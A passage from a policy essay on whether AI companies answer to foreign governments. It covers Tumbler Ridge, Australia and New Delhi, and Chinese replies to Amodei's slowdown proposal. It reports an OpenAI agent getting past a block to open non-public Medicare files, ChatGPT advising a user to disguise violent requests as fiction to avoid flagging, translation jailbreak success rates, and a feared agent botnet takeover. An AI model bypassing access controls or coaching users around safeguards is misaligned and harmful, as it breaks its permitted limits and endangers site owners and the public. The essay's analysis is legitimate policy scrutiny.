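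The Korean case also shows that a law may add little to a promise at first. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government announced that it would impose none for at least a year. The fine would be negligible for Samsung, which signed the pledge in Seoul but did not publish the framework it called for. For now, the law mainly gives the science ministry the authority to investigate a suspected violation and order a company to correct it. Nobody had that authority over the companies that signed in Seoul.

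## Who a company answers to outside its home country

South Korea's science ministry can investigate OpenAI because a Korean law authorises it to. Most governments have no such law, and most people affected by a model have no legal power to investigate its developer. When they ask a company whether it kept its safety commitments, it can answer, ignore them, or reply that it made no commitments to them.

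### What standing is

Standing is the right to demand an account of whether a company kept its promise. Anyone may ask, but the company owes an answer only to those with standing, and it wrongs them if it refuses. Standing is less than the power to punish. Shareholders can question a board at the annual meeting, for example, although they can't fine it. (Lawyers use the word more narrowly, for the right to bring a case to court.)

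The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to think outsiders lack standing. In a 1955 essay on natural rights, he imagined a man who promises a friend to look after the friend's elderly mother. If the man neglects her, she suffers, but Hart held that the right belongs to the friend, because the friend received the promise. By the same reasoning, the White House could complain if Google stopped testing its models for dangerous abilities, but a user in Manila could not, even though the tests protect her.

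If a government put off a law because AI companies had promised to act safely, and the companies then break that promise, the country is worse off than if they had promised nothing. It would be odd to tell its public that the matter doesn't concern them.

Outsiders can also claim standing without having relied on a pledge, and one argument for this is that they are exposed to harm. A family living below a dam may ask its owner how often he inspects it, even if he never promised them inspections. If he has published a schedule, they may ask whether he kept to it, since the schedule is their best evidence about the danger. They have a say only over the promises that affect their safety. A company can't respond individually to hundreds of millions of exposed people, but it can publish its answers for all of them.

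The argument from sovereignty is that a state has authority over what happens on its territory, so it may question a foreign company operating there just as it would a local one. Late in 2026 Ontario's Court of Appeal accepted something like this argument in a copyright case Canadian news publishers brought against OpenAI. The company had argued that it had no physical presence in the province. Bennett Jones' *Ontario Court Of Appeal Confirms Jurisdiction Over OpenAI* (2026) lists the links the judges thought sufficient for the case to go ahead, including that OpenAI collects text from Canadian websites, uses Ontarians' data and sells to Ontario customers.

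A sovereign state can apply its own laws, but a promise that a company made to the US government is not a promise to the Canadian government. Sovereignty also achieves little without leverage. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed policy adviser who guessed that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development.

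The last argument rests on companies' own stated missions. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity. A company that seeks everyone's approval for serving everyone is in a weak position to tell people abroad that its conduct is none of their business. The argument is a good answer to that reply but establishes little else, because a mission to benefit humanity doesn't settle what the company must do for any particular person.

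### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Staff reviewed the conversations and closed the account, but they did not tell the police. OpenAI's vice president for global policy later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that staff had seen no "credible and imminent planning" of violence (O'Leary, 2026). Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured.

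OpenAI had not broken a pledge, because the companies' promises in Washington and Seoul were about models and did not cover reporting users to the police. It also had not clearly broken Canadian privacy law, under which a company "may" disclose personal information if it sees a risk of significant harm, according to Global News' *Minister ‘disappointed’ in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* (2026). Ministers' underlying complaint was that a private company in San Francisco had decided how dangerous a Canadian had to seem before Canadian police heard about her, and did not have to explain the decision to anyone in Canada.

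In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) cautions against assuming that one report would certainly have prevented the attack. But he thinks the public cannot tell whether a safety system works if it relies on a private threshold that nobody can examine.

On 24 February four federal ministers questioned OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, said the next day that he was disappointed the representatives had brought nothing concrete. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said that if the company didn't change its practice very quickly, the government would change it. Jennifer Raso, a law professor at McGill University, thought the ministers should examine their own conduct, since regulating ChatGPT was their job and they hadn't done it.

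### What OpenAI promised Canada

O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting. She wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account it closed in June. She promised that OpenAI would keep improving the criteria with Canadian help, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point users in distress to local services, and get better at catching banned users who come back.

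Solomon said that the letter lacked a detailed plan and appealed to Canadian sovereignty, saying that decisions affecting Canadians "must reflect Canadian laws, Canadian standards, and Canadian expertise", as Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the promises "cold comfort". He wanted a national threshold above which every AI company must report people who are planning violence, with penalties for companies that don't.

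On 4 March Solomon spoke by video to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* points out that most of what Altman agreed to was already in the letter. The main addition was that OpenAI would apply its new criteria to old cases and report to the police any it should have reported before.

This was probably the most valuable promise. OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months" before the letter, apparently before the shooting. If it had reviewed its closed accounts then, it would presumably have found Van Rootselaar's. But the promise comes from Solomon's account of the call, and OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm it when BetaKit asked about the call.

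| Promise | How much outsiders had learned by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Direct contact with Canadian police | Solomon's office said in September that OpenAI was in touch with the federal police's cybercrime centre |
| Review of old cases | The office said OpenAI had undertaken one |
| Better criteria for contacting police | The office said OpenAI had strengthened its processes. In April Solomon was still calling the threshold a "black box" |
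| A report on systems for spotting dangerous and returning users | Canada's AI safety institute was to examine it, and its review of OpenAI was still going on in September |
| Canadian experts in the review of high-risk Canadian cases | OpenAI promised only to assess how it could include them |
| Local services for users in distress | Anyone in Canada could test this, though only by pretending to be in distress |

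When OpenAI made these promises to Canada, Canada stopped being like the mother in Hart's example, who benefits from a promise made to someone else, and became like the friend who receives the promise. It could now ask whether OpenAI had kept its word without arguing from exposure or sovereignty. But it needed to see inside the company to check, and the promises gave it no right to do that.

### Looking into the black box

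On 10 April Solomon announced that the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols, and promised, "We will get accountability", according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Twenty days later he said the institute was still working out with OpenAI what it would get. Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* reports that the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms. A company has fair reasons to protect such information, but a regulator with legal powers wouldn't have had to negotiate the scope of its own inquiry.

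In late September the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. In them the chatbot described how effective a shotgun would be in a crowded classroom and advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction so that OpenAI wouldn't flag her again. Altman had made his promises to Solomon more than six months earlier, but the minister's office admitted that he had not known of these conversations before the magazine published them. It also said that OpenAI's improvements mattered but that calling them sufficient "would be premature", as quoted in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

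A spokesman for the federal police said that every company that received a legal request in their investigation had complied. CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports, however, that OpenAI did not comply when British Columbia's privacy commissioner, an independent regulator, asked for its policies and for details of its chatbot's exchanges with the shooter. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the documents, and the company then asked a court to review the order. Companies are entitled to do that, and the order may be too broad. But O'Leary had promised "an ongoing partnership with federal and provincial governments", and the people of British Columbia could reasonably have expected OpenAI to answer their privacy regulator.

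### Do hard cases make bad law?

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, who teaches health ethics at Simon Fraser University near Vancouver, criticized the promises in *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (2026). He argues that OpenAI will now make the same kind of private decision as before, only more aggressively. Some of the staff who reviewed the account in 2025 wanted to tell the police, but others followed the company's own thresholds and decided against it. In his view, this shows that human review is only as accountable as the institution that conducts it.

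He also thinks the promises regulate the wrong thing, because they concern what people type into ChatGPT and hardly touch how OpenAI builds and tests the model. He thinks that, to pre-empt a binding law, the company offered the least that would relieve the political pressure, though he doesn't accuse it of bad faith. He expects other companies to cite the arrangement as a precedent. He wants parliament to define the threshold and an independent body of professionals to assess the cases.

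Solomon replied on 30 April that "hard cases make bad laws", an old legal saying meaning that a rule made in response to one terrible case tends to fit that case but work badly in others. He said the government had to see OpenAI's information before it could regulate.

The saying has some force here. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, points out that Canada's previous online harms bill deliberately exempted private messages and did not make platforms search for harmful content, after an earlier proposal had drawn heavy criticism for encouraging surveillance. Making chatbot companies look for dangerous users would bring the surveillance back. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compares it to having Google read everyone's email. (The commentator Amber Mac replied that an email service isn't designed to be agreeable and persuasive, which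 is a good reason to regulate the chatbot's answers but a weaker one for reading its users' messages.)

The likely number of false alarms is also a reason for caution. Suppose, for illustration, that five million Canadians use a chatbot, that 20 of them are planning an attack, and that the company's system catches 90% of those 20 but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. The police would receive 18 correct warnings and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than one warning in 250 would concern a real plan. Lowering the threshold would catch at most two more attackers and flag thousands more innocent people. Some of them would be in distress, and Bélisle-Pipon himself worries that such users will stop confiding in chatbots if they think the police may be told.

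Yet these are objections to a law requiring companies to report more users, not to one letting a regulator inspect the threshold for reporting, which needn't involve reading anyone's messages. A hard case can also lead to a bad promise as easily as a bad law. OpenAI wrote its letter within two days of an angry meeting, and nobody consulted the users whose conversations it affects. If Geist is right about the danger to privacy, looser criteria are dangerous whether a parliament or a company adopts them, and a company can adopt them without the debate a parliament must hold first.

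### What Ottawa has done since

Bélisle-Pipon's fear that the promises would replace a law now looks exaggerated. On 30 April the government had not decided whether its planned online safety bill would cover chatbots. By June it had introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would cover them. The bill would require companies behind major chatbots to act responsibly, which includes reducing the risk of harmful output and having a protocol for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. They would also have to publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work, and a new Digital Safety Commission would oversee them. This addresses part of his complaint, since the duties apply to the product as well as to its users.

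British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the federal online safety bill was urgently needed but fell short of what the province wanted, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September she also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be liable for what their systems do. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that existing criminal offences would be enough once Bill C-34 gave the companies legal duties.

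None of this is law yet. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that on 5 December a parliamentary committee had one day of testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass. But for at least the first ten months after the shooting, Canadians had only OpenAI's promises to rely on.

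Ottawa has also looked for help abroad. In September, Solomon and his G7 counterparts discussed a "technology stability board" that would test models before release. It would be modelled on the board that monitors the world's financial system. The board did not exist when Narcity published *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

The victims' families, and later the province, sued OpenAI in California for negligence. Darpan Magazine (2026) reports that the families' lawyers chose an American court partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. Altman had already apologised in writing for not alerting the police. Eby accused the company of abandoning mediation, which he called disgraceful.

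OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the Californian cases, arguing that courts in British Columbia were "best positioned" to hear them, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Its lawyers noted that the witnesses and the police, school and medical records were there. In the Ontario copyright case, it had argued that the United States was clearly the better place, according to Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026). The positions aren't strictly contradictory, because judges weigh where the evidence is in each case. Any defendant will also look for the court that suits it. But a Canadian with a claim against OpenAI could reasonably be unsure which country's courts the company thinks should hear it.

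British Columbia replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal records, was in the United States. On 3 December the Californian judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the logs made public with narrow redactions. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law as a reason to keep them secret, although the province wanted them public. Canadians will therefore get their fullest account so far of what ChatGPT told the shooter through a court in OpenAI's home country rather than through anything the company promised Ottawa.

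### Australia and the Medicare portal

Canada's complaint concerned a customer of OpenAI. In Australia's case, the government had simply put a website on the internet.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine visited a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When it was blocked from some information, the agent got around the block and opened files that were not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, only that it saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that three other Australian sites may have had contact with OpenAI's agents, but the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said those visits appeared entirely normal. He called the impact of the incident relatively minor.

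The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angrier about OpenAI's delay in reporting the intrusion than about the intrusion itself. OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion in August, while reviewing its models' misbehaviour after the attack on Hugging Face. It told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, in an email to a general government mailbox. The message took five more days to reach the national cyber security centre, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. By its own account, OpenAI took at least ten days to report this one, though it may not have been serious enough for that deadline to apply.

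Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" and announced his response from New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. The response included an urgent review of how the government handles AI incidents, a forensic investigation, and advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. He said the lessons would inform planned legislation on AI standards. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. This is a fair question, since neither side had told the other about the breach for nearly three months.

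No pledge obliged OpenAI to notify the owner of a website its agent had broken into. In mid-September the company promised to publish regular reports of its models' misbehaviour, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), but this promise gives victims no right to be told before the public or by a particular date. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* notes that OpenAI had in some cases chosen not to disclose malicious activity at all.

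Australia, however, didn't need a pledge to have standing to demand an explanation. The agent had entered its property without permission, so exposure and sovereignty both supported the demand, and unauthorised access to a computer may be a crime regardless of any promise. Unlike Canada, Australia has never sought a list of promises from OpenAI over the incident. It went straight to investigators and legislation, which seems the better order, although Australia faced a clearer wrong and no privacy dilemma.

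### The commitments in New Delhi

Canada and Australia are rich, English-speaking allies of the United States whose leaders can speak to Altman directly. Most countries have less influence. A United Nations advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, had taken part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on governing AI. None of the twenty companies that had joined the Seoul commitments by December 2025 has its headquarters in Africa or Latin America.

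India used its position as a host to change what companies promise. At its AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which leading foreign developers made alongside Indian ones such as Sarvam. They cover two things:

- sharing anonymised, aggregated findings about how people really use AI, so that governments can make better policy on jobs and skills;
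- strengthening tests of how well models work in different languages and cultural settings, particularly in the global South.

Both are useful to a ministry that has to plan for hundreds of millions of workers and 22 officially recognised languages. An Indian official can now ask a signatory what it tested in Tamil or Marathi, and cite the promise it made in New Delhi.

Some of the companies could keep their promises with little extra effort. Anthropic and OpenAI had each already published studies in 2025 of how people use their chatbots, and that November OpenAI had released IndQA, a set of test questions on Indian languages and culture. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the commitments add something only if the companies now do more than they were already doing. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute criticised the summit's overall outcome as another round of generic voluntary promises.

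The multilingual promise also leaves open what the tests should measure. A model can answer questions well in a language while its safeguards work badly in it. Three computer scientists at Brown University, Yong, Menghini and Bach, showed this in 2023 by translating 520 harmful requests and putting them to GPT-4. In English the model complied with fewer than 1% of them, and in Zulu with 53%. An attacker who tried Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn would have succeeded 79% of the time. (Guarani is an official language of Paraguay.)

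In 2025, government AI institutes led by Singapore's tested two models more recent than GPT-4 in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were still somewhat weaker outside English. A pledge aimed at safety would therefore have companies publish refusal rates by language, whereas a company could keep the New Delhi promise by publishing exam scores.

### What African and Latin American critics find missing

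The most widely shared complaint among African and Latin American critics is also about language. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy calls for AI that reflects African languages and cultures. In March 2023, Latin American researchers meeting in Uruguay issued the Montevideo Declaration, which calls for AI in the region to take account of its cultural particularities. Neither document was a response to the companies' pledges, and the Montevideo Declaration predates the first of them. But both describe what people in the two regions wanted from AI, which differs from what companies promised in Washington and Seoul.

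The people who label data for AI systems have a more direct grievance. In January 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya, employed by the contractor Sama, had taken home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a safety filter for ChatGPT. Six months later OpenAI signed the White House commitments, promising rewards to outsiders who find flaws in the models but nothing to the workers who had helped make them safer.

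In May 2024, 97 Kenyan data labellers and content moderators wrote an open letter to President Biden describing their conditions as modern slavery. Biden was about to receive Kenya's president in Washington. The workers wanted American companies to answer for work done in Nairobi, and their decision to write to Biden suggests they thought the companies' own government was their best chance.

In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that moderators employed by a contractor could sue Meta there, although Meta argued that it did not operate in Kenya. The same argument from sovereignty for hearing claims against a foreign company later succeeded in Ontario.

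Latin American workers describe similar experiences. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project led by the Argentine sociologist Milagros Miceli, trains data workers to research their own workplaces. Its contributors include Venezuelans who label data for online platforms. During Venezuela's economic collapse, many educated people took this work because it paid in dollars. Pay per task could fall without warning, and workers were unlikely to get an explanation if a platform closed their account. Like the Canadian ministers, these workers object to decisions made elsewhere under rules they can't inspect.

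Some scholars think the pledges address the wrong dangers. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in 2020 that foreign technology companies were repeating colonial habits in Africa by importing systems that did not suit its needs or its people. Timnit Gebru, also born in Ethiopia, and three colleagues wrote in 2023 that attention to imagined future AI distracts from harms that companies are causing now, such as exploiting workers and taking data. They were answering an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, but their criticism applies at least as well to the Joint Commitment of 2026, which focuses on cyberattacks and weapons.

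African governments don't necessarily agree that they must choose between addressing present harms and severe risks. Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for control of frontier models, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration. The appeal calls for expertise and testing in every region, which would help with present harms too. No Latin American government signed either text, but Chile and Mexico had signed the ministerial statement in Seoul, so the region's governments have some interest in severe risks. Chile has also led the development of Latam-GPT, a public language model trained on material from the region, which launched in February 2026. It gives the region a way to depend less on foreign companies' promises about language.

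Companies have responded most to the complaint about language. In 2024 OpenAI published test results for GPT-4o in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, although the tests measured knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, not whether the model refused harmful requests. Google has funded the collection of African speech data with universities in the region, and Anthropic has worked with Indian organisations on training data and tests in Indian languages. This work is useful, but it also opens markets, so it is weaker evidence of the companies' sincerity than equally expensive work that attracted no customers would be.

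Companies have done less to improve pay for data workers. The clearest example of a company acting on this is DeepMind, which in 2022 adopted guidelines from the Partnership on AI for hiring people to label data. They include paying at least the local living wage, giving clear instructions and offering workers a way to raise problems. The guidelines are voluntary, and a labeller who works through a contractor may not know which company the data is for, let alone what that company has promised.

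## Safety promises read as competition between the United States and China

Critics in Beijing usually complain that American talk of safety is a way of competing with China, while critics in Nairobi and New Delhi mostly want American companies to promise them more.

A safety proposal can give its author a competitive advantage, even if the author sincerely believes in it. If everybody slows down, the leading company keeps its lead. If everybody has to run expensive tests, a company worth a trillion dollars can pay for them more easily than a start-up can. And if governments keep powerful chips away from countries they distrust, companies in those countries fall behind.

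### Motive and merit

A proposal can be right even if it serves its author. In 1986 the American chemical company DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs, gases used in fridges and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer. DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, but it was also working on substitutes, and some Europeans suspected the Americans of using an environmental scare to win a market. They may have been partly right about DuPont, but the ozone layer was thinning, and it has begun to recover since governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. China joined in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to help poorer ones pay for the change.

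A company's motive matters more when listeners have to take its word. Only Anthropic can see everything its unreleased models do, so a Chinese official who hears that those models are dangerous has good reason to ask what Anthropic gains by saying so. Motive is also a reason to read the terms closely, because a company that stands to profit has probably written them in its own favor. But if other people can check the danger independently, as atmospheric scientists could with ozone depletion, they don't need to settle the company's motive first.

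### The proposal of 12 September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his alarm at an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

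He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
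3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and with attention to how anyone would verify compliance.

Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for safety research. He was not asking anyone to stop training models. Elon Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps.

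In the essay, Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his fear that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks that American companies were "carefully preventing" and, even if they escaped those risks, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible".

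Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models without permission. Distillation trains one model on another's answers, a cheap way to copy some of its abilities. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Anthropic had just accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of routing nearly 300,000 user requests through Claude and passing off the results as its own.

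Amodei expected these measures, if governments carried them out well, to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. In the essay, he thus proposed both cooperating with China and holding it back.

### How Chinese officials and newspapers replied

The Foreign Ministry's reply was fairly mild. When a reporter asked about the essay on 14 September, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, and that all parties should work together. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports no comment from him on whether slowing down was a good idea.

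The Commerce Ministry went further, taking the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI, in remarks that Stan takes from the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid. Stan notes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. President Trump in fact rejected the slowdown the same day and made the opposite accusation, calling the campaign for it a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

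The newspapers were blunter about motives. In an editorial on 14 September, China Daily, a state-owned paper for foreign readers, called the executives' statements a "coordinated play". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the editorial said the executives wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home, and keep investors keen on American AI. The editorial also compared their plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Yet the paper wanted the two countries to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone, and welcomed the talks their governments were planning, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

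The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes its editorial as warning that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". This is a good argument against excluding China only if the risk of losing control is real.

Four days after the Foreign Ministry's reply, the tabloid Global Times published a long investigation, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Its reporters compared the companies' statements with their actions and found them speeding up on computing power, new models and preparations to sell shares. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, told them that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into permanent barriers for everyone else. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University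 in Shanghai, argued that compulsory tests and audits would slow smaller companies more than the leaders.

A commentary of 16 September in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, was probably the reply closest to an official position. It appeared under a pen name that the paper often uses for views on foreign policy. The Straits Times' *AI is not a ‘monopoly of great powers’, China’s top newspaper says* (2026) reports that the commentary accused Washington of double standards on distillation but offered "constructive and professional" discussions. The party controls all of these papers, so their agreement about American motives is closer to one opinion than to several.

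### What Chinese experts said

Chinese researchers also gave their own views at a forum in Hong Kong. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the forum in early December, drawing on a report in the South China Morning Post. Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He didn't want regulators to curb progress over any single worry, but he thought they could restrict systems that might exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

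Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, thought evidence and market forces rather than powerful people with vested interests should set the pace. He pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

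Gao and Gong both rejected a slowdown, but their exceptions bring them quite close to Amodei. A restriction on AI that rewrites its own goals could be stricter than anything in his September essay. Aviation is also an awkward example for an opponent of pacing, because regulators keep a new airliner on the ground until it passes its tests, even if its maker is losing to a competitor. Xue's warning is a good reason to put outside evaluators inside companies. The real disagreement is over Gong's appeal to market forces, because Amodei blames commercial competition for making the race more dangerous.

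No prominent Chinese official or company seems to have endorsed Amodei's plan as a whole. The state press came closest to agreeing with it on 23 September, the day before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington. China Daily's *Cooperation crucial to global AI governance* (2026) called "compelling" an American columnist's argument that the two countries must build global guardrails together. A second opinion article that day, China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), described the executives' call as a "rare display of unity" and asked how to govern AI effectively.

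Some Chinese scientists with no obvious stake in an American lead had already asked for more than Amodei did. In October 2025 the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, signed an international statement against developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

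### Testing the accusation

Most of the Chinese criticism fits into one argument:

1. The proposal would keep the United States ahead of China.
2. The companies behind it would profit from it.
3. Their conduct shows that they don't believe in the danger.
4. Safety is therefore a pretext, and China should reject the proposal.

The first premise is true, since Amodei himself says he wants a larger American lead. But that wish also follows from his case for slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimates that China is six to seven months behind. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese ones continued at full speed, a seven-month lead would disappear after 14 months. The Americans would have made seven months' worth of progress in that time, so they would have gained seven months for safety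 research, the same as their lead. This holds for any other reduced speed, so on these assumptions a country can never gain more time than its lead.

The United States could slow down for the year or two that Amodei wanted without losing its lead only if it widened that lead or persuaded China to slow down too. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not distill American companies' models or reuse methods those companies had already proven. So someone who cared only about safety, and who shared Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead, could also support restrictions on chips and distillation.

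Chinese officials have little reason to welcome American caution that depends on China falling further behind. KPBS reports that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, asked what cooperation on safety would look like when the United States also restricts China's access to computing power. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University, told Bloomberg that if Washington wanted cooperation, China would want it to remove export controls and other "containment measures."

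ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate on its own without losing its lead, because if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to follow and would slow down too. If so, the restrictions on China are less necessary than Amodei thinks.

The restrictions may also never seem sufficient to Washington. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Without a defined lead, Washington could keep tightening the restrictions without ever starting the slowdown. Qian is worried about American policy and isn't speaking for Beijing, but this possibility is the best reason for China to distrust the plan.

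Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps secret, while many Chinese companies publish theirs and charge much less. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told the Global Times that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted restrictions to protect his company's competitive advantage, according to People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The restrictions would certainly help Anthropic. There is also a safety reason to oppose distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), since the copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, but the commercial reason would be enough for Anthropic to oppose it.

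The essay's timing also looks suspicious. The Global Times points out that it appeared the day after news that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares worth $100 billion, at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Zhang suggested that a slowdown would let the company present weak revenue growth as responsible leadership. But *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) notes that the essay came four days after a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, alarmed the public with his warnings about AI, so either event could explain the date.

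Amodei's views on China, at least, predate the share sale. In February 2025 he discussed how to update export controls in an interview with ChinaTalk. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that China would be most likely to engage on safety if the United States kept its advantage in computing power. The new element in September was the slowdown, the part most likely to cost Anthropic money.

Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argues that a company which persuades people that AI will decide the future of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", and investors value it more highly. He may well be right, but this would apply to almost anything an AI company said. On his account, a company advertises its models whether it boasts or warns about them, so readers can't use his argument to tell a sincere warning from a cynical one.

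In the United States, David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made the same accusation when he called the slowdown proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written in its own interest. Chinese readers also have precedents for suspecting American companies that mention China. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Unlike Zuckerberg, who used China as a reason to avoid limits, Amodei uses it to argue about how strict they can be.

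The Global Times argues that Anthropic would act differently if it believed in slowing down. It lists what the company had recently agreed to spend on computing power, including $35 billion with one supplier, $45 billion with another, and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years.

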